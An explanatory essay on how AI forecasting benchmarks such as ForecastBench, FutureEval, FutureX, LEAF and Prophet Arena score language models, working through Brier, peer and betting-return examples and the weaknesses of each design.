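Half of the questions in a current round are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER). The organizers prefer heavily traded questions because these tend to be better written. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give an example from the September 2025 round, a question on whether hostilities between Pakistan and India would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, with at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September 2025. The forecaster gives one probability.

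That question had two days left, so a forecaster mainly needed to know what had happened since June. Many market questions are nearly settled like this. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's published code and data, forum user Dominus (2026) found that about half of these questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in a template from a regularly updated data series. One from the same round asked whether there would be more riots in the Philippines in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30-day period over the previous 360 days. The data come from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. A program can write thousands of questions by changing the country, the type of event and the date, and score the forecasts as soon as the data arrive. If the database later revises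 its figures, ForecastBench rescores the forecasts.

For each dataset question, the forecaster gives up to eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after the deadline. The date in the riots question is 90 days away. The longest horizons supply the long-range questions that earlier benchmarks lacked, but by December 2026 only the first five dates had passed for the forecasts made in July 2024. The three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034. Karger and colleagues had a grant to maintain the benchmark until at least mid-2027.

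### Scoring a market question before it resolves

Market questions can also stay open for years. In the original design, ForecastBench scored a forecast on an open market question against the previous day's crowd forecast. If a model's forecast was 70% and the crowd's was 60%, the provisional score was (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. If the event happened, the final score would be (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Karger and colleagues justify the provisional score by noting that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

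This method lets every question count toward the scores from the start. Without it, a question such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" could count before 2030 only if the answer was Yes, as with the Starship question.

However, a forecaster who knows more than the crowd gets a worse provisional score than one who copies it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and the crowd's forecast stays at 60%. A forecaster who copies the crowd gets a provisional score of 0, and one who reports 90% gets 0.09, where lower is better. Once the question resolves, the copier's expected score is 0.18 and the better-informed forecaster's is 0.09, so the ranking reverses. Provisional scores are also lower overall, because they leave out the uncertainty that remains even when the crowd's probability is correct.

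The main leaderboard now seems to count only resolved market questions, because Dominus could reproduce the superforecasters' published market score from those alone. That brings back the problem with early resolution. If the market gives a Mars landing 3% and a forecaster gives it 10%, an early Yes would improve the forecaster's Brier score on that question by 0.13 relative to the market. A No would worsen it by only 0.009, and the question couldn't resolve No until 2030.

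### Filling in missing answers

A model that answers only the easy questions would have an unfair advantage, so ForecastBench requires a forecast on every question and fills in any that are missing. In the original design, it entered 50% for missing forecasts on dataset questions and the crowd forecast on the due date for missing forecasts on market questions. A weak model could improve its score by leaving the market questions blank. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some may find the rule too generous, but they did not want anyone to gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites. They report that the top models answered every question, so the rule did not affect those models' scores.

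The rule has since become stricter. According to Dominus, a model must now answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and ForecastBench fills in 50% for each missing forecast. Leaving a market question blank now usually worsens the score, because the market price is nearly always a better forecast than 50%.

### Asking about two events together

Half of the original 1,000 questions were combination questions, which paired two other questions and asked for the probability of each possible outcome: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, will reach a record high and whether the United States will enter a recession. A good forecaster has to consider that a record high is less likely in a recession.

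Suppose a record has a 60% chance and a recession has a 20% chance, but the chance of a record falls to 20% if there is a recession. The chance of both is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A forecaster who treats the events as independent gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%.

| | Independent events | With the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Record and recession | 12% | 4% |
| Record, no recession | 48% | 56% |
| Recession, no record | 8% | 16% |
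| Neither | 32% | 24% |

The forecasts that ignore the correlation are wrong by eight percentage points in every row. Since an error of that size adds its square to the expected Brier score, they score 0.157 on average and the correct ones 0.150. In general, the cost of ignoring the correlation is

[P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)]².

This is 0.0064 in the example and at most 0.0625, a value it reaches when two events that each have a 50% chance always happen together or never do. Most pairs in the question bank are much less closely related than a recession and a stock market record, so a score on joint questions depends mainly on how well the forecaster judges each event separately.

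The language models still did badly on joint questions. In the first round, the best model score with these questions included was 0.130, from GPT-4o, compared with 0.096 for the public and 0.076 for superforecasters (lower is better). The people had not answered any joint questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their forecasts for the single events. They argue that this underestimates how well people would have done, because people could have allowed for correlation between the events. But it also guaranteed that each person's four probabilities added up to 100%, while a model's might not. Multiplying the models' own single-event forecasts in the same way would show whether they misjudged the events or only failed to combine their forecasts properly.

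ForecastBench appears to have dropped these joint questions. A current round has only the 250 market and 250 dataset questions, and Dominus reports that a market question now takes one forecast and a dataset question at most eight, whereas joint questions took four or 32. The skill they tested is still of interest because a joint forecast can be used to calculate a conditional one. Dividing the 4% chance of both events by the 20% chance of a recession gives a 20% chance of a record if there is a recession. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions, and that it was preparing a new experiment.

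### The first results

For the first round, Karger and colleagues tested 17 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also gave 200 of the single-event questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. They recruited the public group through Facebook and the survey site Prolific, and each member spent an hour on 20 questions. The superforecasters had nine days. They first worked alone on 20 questions each, then saw one another's forecasts, discussed them, and could answer more questions. Each question received an average of 49 forecasts from the public and eight from superforecasters, and the researchers scored each group's median forecast.

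The table gives Brier scores for forecasts up to 180 days ahead. The overall score is the average of the other two.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, shown market prices | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
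| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The best model, Claude, was about as accurate as the median forecast from a group of people with little or no forecasting experience. The group could see market prices, so the fairer comparison is with the version of Claude that was also given them. Claude did better than the group on dataset questions and worse on market questions.

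Karger and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether the superforecasters' lead over Claude could be chance. A bootstrap draws many new samples at random from the existing results, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates the difference in scores each time. The p-value was below 0.001, which means that a lead this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally accurate. The 95% confidence intervals for their separate scores overlap (0.076 to 0.116 for superforecasters and 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude), which is compatible with this result because both answered the same questions. An unusually hard set would have made both scores worse without changing the difference much.

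The results come from 498 forecasts, 422 on dataset questions and 76 on market questions. The dataset forecasts include up to four for the same question, each for a different date, so they provide less independent evidence than 422 forecasts on separate questions would. Since the two types have equal weight in the overall score, each market forecast counts about five and a half times as much as a dataset forecast.

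Some of the market scores were provisional. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions had resolved. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on those questions and the market price on the due date scored 0.100. The superforecasters' good result on market questions therefore did not depend on the provisional scores.

News articles did not improve the models' forecasts. Claude's overall score was 0.127 with both news and prices and 0.122 with prices alone. The same search system had clearly improved forecasts in the tests by Halawi and colleagues. On the full set of 1,000 questions, Claude scored 0.123 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.126, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), even with more than 6,000 forecasts.

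Karger and colleagues also found that models trained with more computing power forecast better. They extended the trend to estimate how much computing power a model would need to match superforecasters, but the upper end of their 95% confidence interval was about 900 times the lower end. The estimate was therefore of little use for predicting when a model would match superforecasters.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

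The superforecasters answered questions only in July 2024, and new models answer different questions every two weeks. Ordinary Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier questions. In October 2025, ForecastBench therefore adopted the difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = average of (Brier score − question difficulty) + C.

A lower adjusted score is still better. C is the average difficulty of all the questions, and adding it puts the result back on the familiar scale. According to Dominus, the difficulty of a market question on the main leaderboard is the Brier score of the market price on the due date, so anyone who submitted exactly those prices would have an adjusted score of C.

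Suppose that four questions make up the whole pool, and that Mia answers two easy ones and Tom two hard ones.

| | Market price | Outcome | Difficulty | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Mia | 10% | No | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Tom | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Tom | 40% | No | 0.16 | 30% | 0.09 |

Mia has a better (lower) average Brier score than Tom, 0.025 against 0.125, but Tom ranks ahead after adjusting for question difficulty. Mia did worse than the market on both of her questions, by an average of 0.019, and Tom did better than the market on both of his, by an average of 0.080. Adding the average difficulty of the four questions, 0.106, to each one's average difference from the market (positive for Mia, negative for Tom) gives adjusted scores of about 0.124 for Mia and 0.026 for Tom.

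The adjustment assumes that a question that is harder for the market is harder for every forecaster by the same amount. Dominus tested this on 423,396 market forecasts and found that when a question's difficulty rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's Brier score rose by only about 0.067. The adjustment therefore makes forecasters who get hard questions look better than they should. Fewer of the superforecasters' questions had market prices near 0% or 100%, and more had prices in the middle, but the effects of these two differences nearly cancel out. Dominus estimates that correcting for them would increase the superforecasters' lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

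Published scores can also change when the forecasts do not. The superforecasters' market score on the Brier Index, the percentage scale that Kučinskas and colleagues introduced in March 2026, fell from 80.3% to 75.6% between April and August of that year because the average difficulty of the question pool, C, rose by 37% as more questions resolved. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, although all scores on the leaderboard on a given day use the same C.

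Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them. It uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's ability, the question's difficulty, and random error. The model can compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions, as long as they are connected through questions shared with other forecasters.

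For example, suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an old model scored 0.14. On the 2025 questions, the old model scored 0.17 and a new model scored 0.12. The old model's scores suggest that the 2025 questions were harder by 0.03. The new model would then have scored about 0.09 on the 2024 questions, slightly better than the superforecasters.

This works only if the old model was equally good in both years. Zhang and Stadie found that models forecast less well as events get further from their knowledge cutoffs. If ageing knowledge accounts for 0.02 of the old model's decline, the later questions were harder by only 0.01. The new model's equivalent score is then 0.11, slightly worse than the superforecasters'. ForecastBench reduces this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their cutoff, but a model's forecasts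 can also get worse within that year. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison depended entirely on links through other models.

The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ability was known. According to Dominus, the institute reported that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. This is good evidence for using the adjustment, though the simulation may omit complications that its designers did not anticipate.

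### Three leaderboards and a 50-day wait

The 2025 update also separated unaided models from more elaborate systems. The baseline leaderboard is for models without tools, extra training or market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search and combining several models, and gives entrants the market prices. It is the main leaderboard, and the institute uses it to compare AI systems with superforecasters.

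Models score much higher on ForecastBench's market questions when they are given the market prices. ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without prices, and Dominus reports median scores of 68.1% with them and 51.5% without. Always answering 50% would score 50%, so the models had little useful information about these questions beyond the prices. They would have done better by copying the prices, which would score 70.9%.

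Some models nearly copied the market prices they were given. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. This put GPT-4.5 first among the models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. The baseline leaderboard is a better test of what a model can predict on its own, but the organizers told Dominus that they plan to retire it. They had already warned that models with web search could find the prices themselves, which would blur the difference between the two leaderboards.

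A new model joins the tournament leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because earlier rankings are too unstable. Even at 50 days, only about 70% of the models in the top quarter stay there, according to Dominus's account of the institute's analysis. By then, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts can have come due, so a model's first ranking does not measure how well it forecasts a year ahead.

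The preliminary leaderboard gives faster results by listing a model once 225 of its dataset forecasts have resolved, usually after about ten days. It leaves out market questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), Good Judgment objects to using this leaderboard as evidence that AI has caught up with people. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its objection to relying on early results is sound.

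### Do the questions resemble time-series prediction?

Good Judgment argues more broadly that dataset questions suit computers because they come with plenty of past data, clear base rates and quick feedback. It says much the same of some market questions, such as those about commodity prices or the number of casualties in a continuing war. Developers also now know the templates and data sources, so they can prepare for them in a way that the superforecasters of 2024 could not.

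A simple rule could do well on some of the templates, such as the question of whether the next 30 days will have more riots than the average. If a country has two riots a month for eleven months and 26 in the twelfth, the average is four, so always answering No would be correct for eleven of the twelve months without any knowledge of the country's politics. Running a basic statistical program on the same questions would show how much of a model's dataset score requires more than simple statistics.

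The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) partly accepts the criticism. It suggests that models may have an advantage on dataset questions because they can look up a lot of data and work out base rates, and it describes market questions as in some ways a better test of human-like skill. Weighting the two types equally limits the effect on the overall score, but the templated dataset questions still make up half of that score.

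The question bank itself looks even more lopsided. These were its contents in 2024.

| Source | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED (conflict and protest) | Dataset | 3,220 |
| Yahoo Finance (share prices) | Dataset | 509 |
| Wikipedia (records, ratings and similar) | Dataset | 428 |
| FRED (economic statistics) | Dataset | 166 |
| DBnomics (other statistics) | Dataset | 52 |
| Polymarket | Market | 915 |
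| Metaculus | Market | 722 |
| Manifold | Market | 405 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Market | 18 |

ACLED supplies half of the 6,435 questions in the bank and nearly three quarters of the dataset questions. According to Karger and colleagues, the organizers aim to take the same number of questions from every source in each round, and then to spread them evenly over subjects. With 250 dataset questions from five sources, ACLED would supply about 50, or a tenth of the round. If the organizers drew questions at random from the whole bank, ForecastBench would mostly test how well models predict counts of protests and armed clashes.

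Equal sampling resolves the objection about conflict data but gives the small sources much more weight. Taking 50 questions from DBnomics in every round would use nearly all of its 52, so developers would see the same few series repeatedly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had only 18 questions, too few for an equal share of the market half. Equal sampling also can't make the dataset questions less like time-series prediction, since all five sources are data series.

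In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that in the autumn it would collect new forecasts from superforecasters, update the dataset questions, and add questions answered with quantiles instead of a single probability. The new forecasts would allow a direct comparison between superforecasters and current models on the same questions. In early December, it was unclear whether any of these changes had happened. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander still cited the July announcement for ForecastBench's results.

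## What do live tournaments, agent leaderboards and trading tests add?

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard ranks complete systems, so readers cannot tell whether the winner had a better model, a better prompt or a better way of finding news. Other live benchmarks keep some of these the same for every entrant. Metaculus' *FutureEval* compares models under one prompt on its leaderboard and runs a separate tournament in which developers build their bots however they like. *FutureX* (2025) gives every agent the same questions but leaves the searching to the agent. Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena supplies both the questions and the evidence.

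| Benchmark | Same for every entrant | Differs between entrants |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval model leaderboard | Questions, prompt | Model |
| FutureEval bot tournament | Questions | Model, prompt, search, everything else |
| FutureX | Questions, forecast date, time limit | Model, search |
| Prophet Arena | Questions, news, market prices | Model |

Giving models the same evidence makes the comparison between them cleaner, but it doesn't test their ability to find evidence, which forecasters need. In Bench to the Future 2, the top-ranked model changed when all the models read the same research.

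### FutureEval

Metaculus launched FutureEval in February 2026 as the new site for the bot tournaments it had run since 2024. For the model leaderboard, it runs major models on most of its open questions with a prompt that has hardly changed since 2024. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. The model must state how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, and describe one scenario that would lead to each answer. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

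The main bot tournament takes place every four months and has $50,000 in prizes. A smaller one, MiniBench, runs every two weeks with $1,000 in prizes, so developers can see sooner whether a change has helped. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Bots answer some questions with a single probability and others with probabilities over several options or a range of numbers.

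Ten professional forecasters, hand-picked by Metaculus, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It also combined the best bots into a team to compare with the professionals, choosing the team by results on questions the professionals did not answer. Using results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on them and made the team look better than it was.

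### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus bases its tournament scores on the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a bot's peer score is

100 × (ln p − average of ln pⱼ),

where p is the probability the bot gave to what happened, and the average covers the probabilities pⱼ that the other bots gave to it. Higher is better. Suppose that three bots forecast the same event.

| | Forecast | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it does not |
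|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| Bot B | 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| Bot C | 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 |

If the event happens, bot A's logarithmic score is ln 0.8 = −0.22, and the average for the other two is (−0.51 − 0.92)/2 = −0.71. Multiplying the difference of 0.49 by 100 gives bot A a peer score of 49. Each column adds up to zero because the differences above and below the average cancel out. A hard question lowers everyone's logarithmic score but leaves the average peer score at zero, so peer scores adjust for difficulty automatically.

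The head-to-head score compares only two forecasters, such as the bot team and the professional team:

100 × ln(p for the bots / p for the professionals).

If the bots forecast 80% and the professionals forecast 90%, the bots score −11.8 if the event happens and +69.3 if it does not. A team can therefore win most questions by small margins and still lose overall. In spring 2026, the average score was close to zero, with the professionals slightly ahead.

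Peer scores depend on who else enters. The winner of the spring tournament, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9. On yes-or-no questions, that would mean giving the true outcome about 21% more probability than a typical rival did, for example 60% where the rival gave 50%. Adding fifty weak bots would raise GreeneiBot2's score without any change in its forecasts, so comparing a bot's peer scores from different seasons doesn't measure progress.

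Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, not the average, because a bot that answers few questions can get a high average by luck. A skipped question adds nothing to the sum, so a good bot that skips one misses points it would probably have earned. Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than SynapseSeer (18.3 against 16.9) but finished two places lower because it answered only about 228 questions, while SynapseSeer answered 296.

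Even with nearly 300 questions, the order within the top ten is uncertain. GreeneiBot2's 95% confidence interval was 15.2 to 22.6, and the tenth-placed bot's was 9.2 to 18.6. The order on the model leaderboard is also uncertain. GPT-5.1 came first among Metaculus's 65 in-house bots, with an average score of 11.3 against the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 8.9, GPT-5.2 had 8.6 and the older model o3 had 8.5, and all four confidence intervals overlap.

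### How much the rest of the bot matters

Metaculus also enters its own bots in the main tournament, which shows how well a model forecasts with a simple prompt and a supply of news. A bot running OpenAI's o1 won in early 2025, and one running o3 came second in the next tournament. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty.

Developers seem to have become better at building the software around the model. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after the previous tournament and similarly concluded that other design choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading model. It has estimated that good supporting software is worth about nine months of model progress, but only for a bot that already has a strong model.

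It is harder to say which parts of the software help. GreeneiBot2's developer says the bot gathers material from several search services, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question, and combines several runs. Metaculus reports this description but does not attribute the win to any part of it. In its surveys, prize winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other entrants, but developers who add sources probably also put more work into the rest of the bot. Isolating the effect of the extra sources would require running the same bot with and without them on the same questions.

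Papers on forecasting agents often leave out information needed to compare the agents. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the software around the model. None of the eight papers on agents reported how much the agents cost to run, so readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a better method or a larger budget.

### FutureX

Researchers at ByteDance built FutureX with three universities. They wanted a live benchmark that did not depend on prediction markets, whose questions they considered too easy and often subjective. A program collected 2,008 websites, language models cut the list to 636, and people chose 195 of those, including news sites, government statistics pages, stock exchanges and entertainment charts.

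Most of the questions come from templates, as ForecastBench's dataset questions do. One template asks which car will hold a given rank on a given chart at Dongchedi, a Chinese car review site, and a program fills in a new rank, chart and date each time. Together, 132 daily and weekly templates produce 498 questions a week. Market questions make up a small part of the total. In one week of July 2025, filtering cut them from 487 to 36, mostly by removing subjective questions and yes-or-no questions, which are easy to guess.

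Each agent forecasts up to a week ahead. It gets up to 30 minutes per question and can search the live web without a date filter. After the date has passed, the program visits the source website up to four times a day and a language model extracts the answer. This succeeds for more than 97% of questions.

The questions belong to four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Type of question | Weight in overall score |
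|---|---|---|
| 1 | One correct answer from a few options | 10% |
| 2 | Several correct answers from many options | 20% |
| 3 | No options, outcome changes little from day to day | 30% |
| 4 | No options, outcome changes a lot | 40% |

For a ranking, such as the ten highest-earning films, an agent scores 1 if it has every position right. Otherwise it scores 0.8 times the share of the correct items that it named. For a number, the score is

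max(0, 1 − ((Y − Ŷ)/σ)²),

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ the forecast, and σ the standard deviation of the figure over the previous seven days. If an index has had a standard deviation of 5 points, a forecast that misses by 2 scores 0.84 and one that misses by 5 scores zero.

The paper gives two conflicting scoring rules for Level 2. In its description of the levels, a single wrong option reduces the score to zero, but its formula uses the F1 score, which gives partial credit. An agent that picks both correct options and one wrong one would score 0 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second.

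ByteDance's researchers tested 25 models and agents on 1,272 events between 20 July and 3 August 2025. Grok-4 scored highest overall, followed by Google's Gemini Deep Research agent. Scores fell with each level, and most systems got almost nothing right at Level 4. Search helped most at Level 3, where the answer is fairly stable and an agent mainly has to find the latest figures.

Search gave no clear advantage at the two easier levels, where ByteDance's own model, Doubao-Seed1.6-Thinking, outscored several search agents without using the web. The researchers suggest that its stored knowledge was enough for these questions. It may also have had an advantage because a related ByteDance model, Seed1.5-Thinking, had added unrelated options to the market questions to make them harder, and a model from the same family might recognize those options more easily.

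Scores at Levels 3 and 4 would be easier to interpret next to the score of a simple forecasting rule, such as copying today's list. If nine of today's top ten films are still in the top ten next week, this rule scores 0.72. The researchers did remove charts that almost never change, which limits how well this rule can score.

FutureX later became a weekly competition. By March 2026, teams were submitting forecasts on Wednesdays, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). That paper used the official scores for one week of that month, which is a short test given that the most volatile questions carry 40% of the weight.

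### What is lost without probabilities

FutureX agents give answers without probabilities, so their scores, like accuracy, don't reflect how confident they were. This makes it impossible to check whether the agents are well calibrated or to compare them properly with a market price.

The missing probability matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast. Suppose sandbags cost $1,000 and would prevent $10,000 of flood damage. Buying them is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 10%. A forecaster who names only the most likely outcome answers "no flood" whether the chance is 2% or 40%.

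An agent that can't attach a probability to its answer can express doubt only by refusing to answer. *FutureX-Pro* (2026), which extends FutureX to finance, retail, public health and natural disasters, shows how much the scoring of refusals can affect the ranking. On questions about official disease statistics, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused nearly 60% of the time and GPT-5 never refused. GPT-5 led when refusals counted as failures, but when only answered questions counted, Qwen3-Max came first and DeepSeek second. Neither ranking is fair, since counting refusals as failures gives agents no credit for recognizing their uncertainty, and ignoring refusals rewards them for skipping hard questions.

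The retail questions do ask for probabilities. Agents predict the sales of products on the shopping site Temu and spread 100% over the figures they consider likely. The score is

Σ pᵢ S(vᵢ, y),

where pᵢ is the probability on the figure vᵢ, and S is between 0 and 1 depending on how close that figure is to the true sales y. Because the formula is linear in the probabilities, it does not reward honest ones. Suppose an agent thinks that there is a 60% chance that sales will fall in one range and a 40% chance that they will fall in the next. If it reports this, it expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it puts 100% on the first range, it expects 0.60.

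Most models in FutureX-Pro scored higher when they gave several figures than when they gave one. The paper presents this as evidence of good calibration, but the score cannot support that conclusion because a set of figures receives the weighted average of the scores each would receive alone. The set can therefore beat a single guess only if that guess scored worse than the alternatives did on average. Asking for several figures may have led the models to produce better ones.

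### Searching or forecasting?

Some of FutureX-Pro's disaster questions are about what an official bulletin will report, such as the share of the United States in severe drought. GPT-5 and Grok did well on these questions, and FutureX-Pro takes this as proof that "the answer information is accessible online". If the answers were online before the agents responded, the questions tested the agents' ability to search rather than to forecast.

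FutureX-Search, a companion test, measures search alone by rewriting old FutureX questions in the past tense. GPT-5.1 answered 71.8% of the direct questions correctly and Grok-4 53.8%, even though the answers were already public. The test leaves out questions that nearly every model had forecast correctly, so these figures understate how well agents search in general. They still suggest that some failures on FutureX come from agents failing to find or read the right page.

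FutureX-Pro's finance questions ask for figures such as a company's closing share price. A forecast scores 80 out of 100 if it is off by 1%, and zero if it is off by 5% or more. In late 2025, GPT-5 averaged 46.4 on single-day figures and Grok-4 averaged 41.3. FutureX-Pro claims that high scores on this measure reflect real insight into the market, but it compares the models only with one another. Simply repeating a share's last price would score 60 if the price moved 2% between the forecast and the target day.

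*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison. The benchmark covers Polymarket events, the direction of share and commodity prices, and numerical series such as temperatures, electricity demand and closing prices. On market prices, the 16 language models did not beat simple rules such as repeating the last value. On the numerical series overall, most models did about as well as specialized forecasting programs that read no text.

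News helped more with the other two tasks. Giving the proprietary models a list of relevant events improved their scores by about 30% on price directions and 25% on event probabilities. Every model received the same list, which an agent running on Gemini had compiled. The agent also explained how each event would affect the target, but specialists agreed with only 17.3% of the explanations, so Tan and colleagues left them all out of the test.

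Tan and colleagues call LEAF a living benchmark because they plan to keep replacing the questions, but they collect events for periods that have already passed. It is therefore closer to a regularly renewed backtest than to FutureEval, and later information can leak in. Two more agents check the publication date of each event to prevent this. Forty-seven specialists examined 500 cases and found that the checks had cut leaks from 8.6% to 1.6%. Those rates are per event, so the rate per forecast is higher.

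### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena adds 20 events a day from Kalshi, an American prediction market. GPT-4o searches the web for news about each event, and every model receives the news it compiles, along with the latest prices and trading volumes. Because the models share the same evidence, differences in score come from how they use it rather than how well they search. On average, the models did best with both news and prices and worst with neither.

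Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours before an event was settled. In those hours, the market price quickly reflects breaking news, and scores depend mostly on who has the latest information. Several leading models forecast better than the market when the event was far off, but the market became more accurate than they were as the event approached.

The other unusual feature is a test of whether the forecasts would make money. Besides Yes contracts, Kalshi sells No contracts, which pay $1 if the event does not happen. For each market, the test puts $1 on Yes if

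p/q(Yes) ≥ (1 − p)/q(No),

where p is the model's probability and the two q's are the contract prices. Otherwise it puts $1 on No. If Yes costs 40 cents and wins, the dollar has bought 2.5 contracts and returns $2.50. An average return of $1 means breaking even.

| | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
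| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

All of these bets lost money on average. Yang and colleagues write that leading models consistently had better returns than the market baseline, but of the five models here, only GPT-5 and Claude beat the baseline, which lost about ten cents per dollar. The baseline's forecast equals the market price, so neither contract is a better bet according to that forecast, and the betting rule breaks ties by buying Yes.

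The two columns rank the models differently. Claude had a worse Brier score than Grok but a better return. That difference could be luck, since Claude's return has a margin of error of ten cents, but the two measures can also rank models differently without luck.

### How a worse forecaster can earn more

Take two markets and two imaginary forecasters, Nora and Omar, who put $1 on each market under the same rule.

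| | True chance | Price of Yes | Nora's forecast | Omar's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 60% | 50 cents | 49% | 70% |
| Market B | 90% | 90 cents | 90% | 60% |
| Expected Brier score | | | 0.171 | 0.215 |
| Expected return on $1 | | | $0.90 | $1.10 |

Nora is clearly the better forecaster by the Brier score, but in market A, where the price is wrong, her forecast is just on the wrong side of it. She buys No at 50 cents, which wins 40% of the time and returns an average of 80 cents per dollar spent. Omar buys Yes, which wins 60% of the time and returns an average of $1.20 per dollar spent.

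In market B, Omar is wrong by 30 points, which adds 0.09 to his expected Brier score for that market. He still breaks even on average because the price is right, and he pays 10 cents for a No contract that wins one time in ten. Nora also breaks even on average with her Yes contract at 90 cents. Expected profit depends on choosing the right side in markets where the price is wrong, while the Brier score includes errors in every market.

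A fee of two cents per contract would cut Omar's expected return to $1.15 in market A and 83 cents in market B. His average would then be 99 cents, turning the 10% profit into a 1% loss. The fee reduces returns most on cheap contracts, where it is a larger share of the price.

The size of each bet matters too. The test stakes $1 whether the model disagrees with the price by one point or by forty, but a real trader would stake more when more confident. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, gives the share of a trader's money to stake for the fastest long-run growth. For a contract at 50 cents, that share is 2p − 1, where p is the trader's probability that it pays out. Someone who correctly puts market A at 60% would stake 20%, and over many such bets their money would grow by about 2% per bet. Omar, at 70%, would stake 40%, and his money would slowly shrink even though he is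 right that the contract is underpriced. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) found in a small replay of past markets that changing the choice of markets, bet sizes and risk limits changed the results even when the forecasts stayed the same. The M6 financial forecasting competition also highlighted the difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions.

### Simulated bets and real money

Prophet Arena's bets are hypothetical, as are those in most of this research. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that every model it tested would have made a profit on Polymarket, although none had a better Brier score than the market. The profit calculation allowed one cent per trade for fees and for the gap between the quoted price and the price a buyer pays.

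Its betting rule may explain part of the difference from Prophet Arena. It buys one contract in each market, so it risks only one cent on a contract priced at one cent. Prophet Arena bets a dollar, which buys 100 such contracts and returns $100 if they win and nothing if they lose. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contain 72,136 markets, about 53 per event, and many of them must be long shots, such as the weaker teams in a championship. A few surprise results can therefore greatly change a model's average return.

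*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six leading models real money to trade on their own for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi. On Polymarket, where they could choose markets from the whole exchange, they lost an average of 1.1%. The same models traded on both sites, so the difference in returns cannot reflect forecasting ability alone.

A later group of models traded with simulated money for three days in March 2026. GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on Kalshi from five trades, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.11% over 46 trades. These results do not show that the newer models trade better than the earlier six, because five trades could easily gain 1% by luck and simulated orders always go through at the quoted price.

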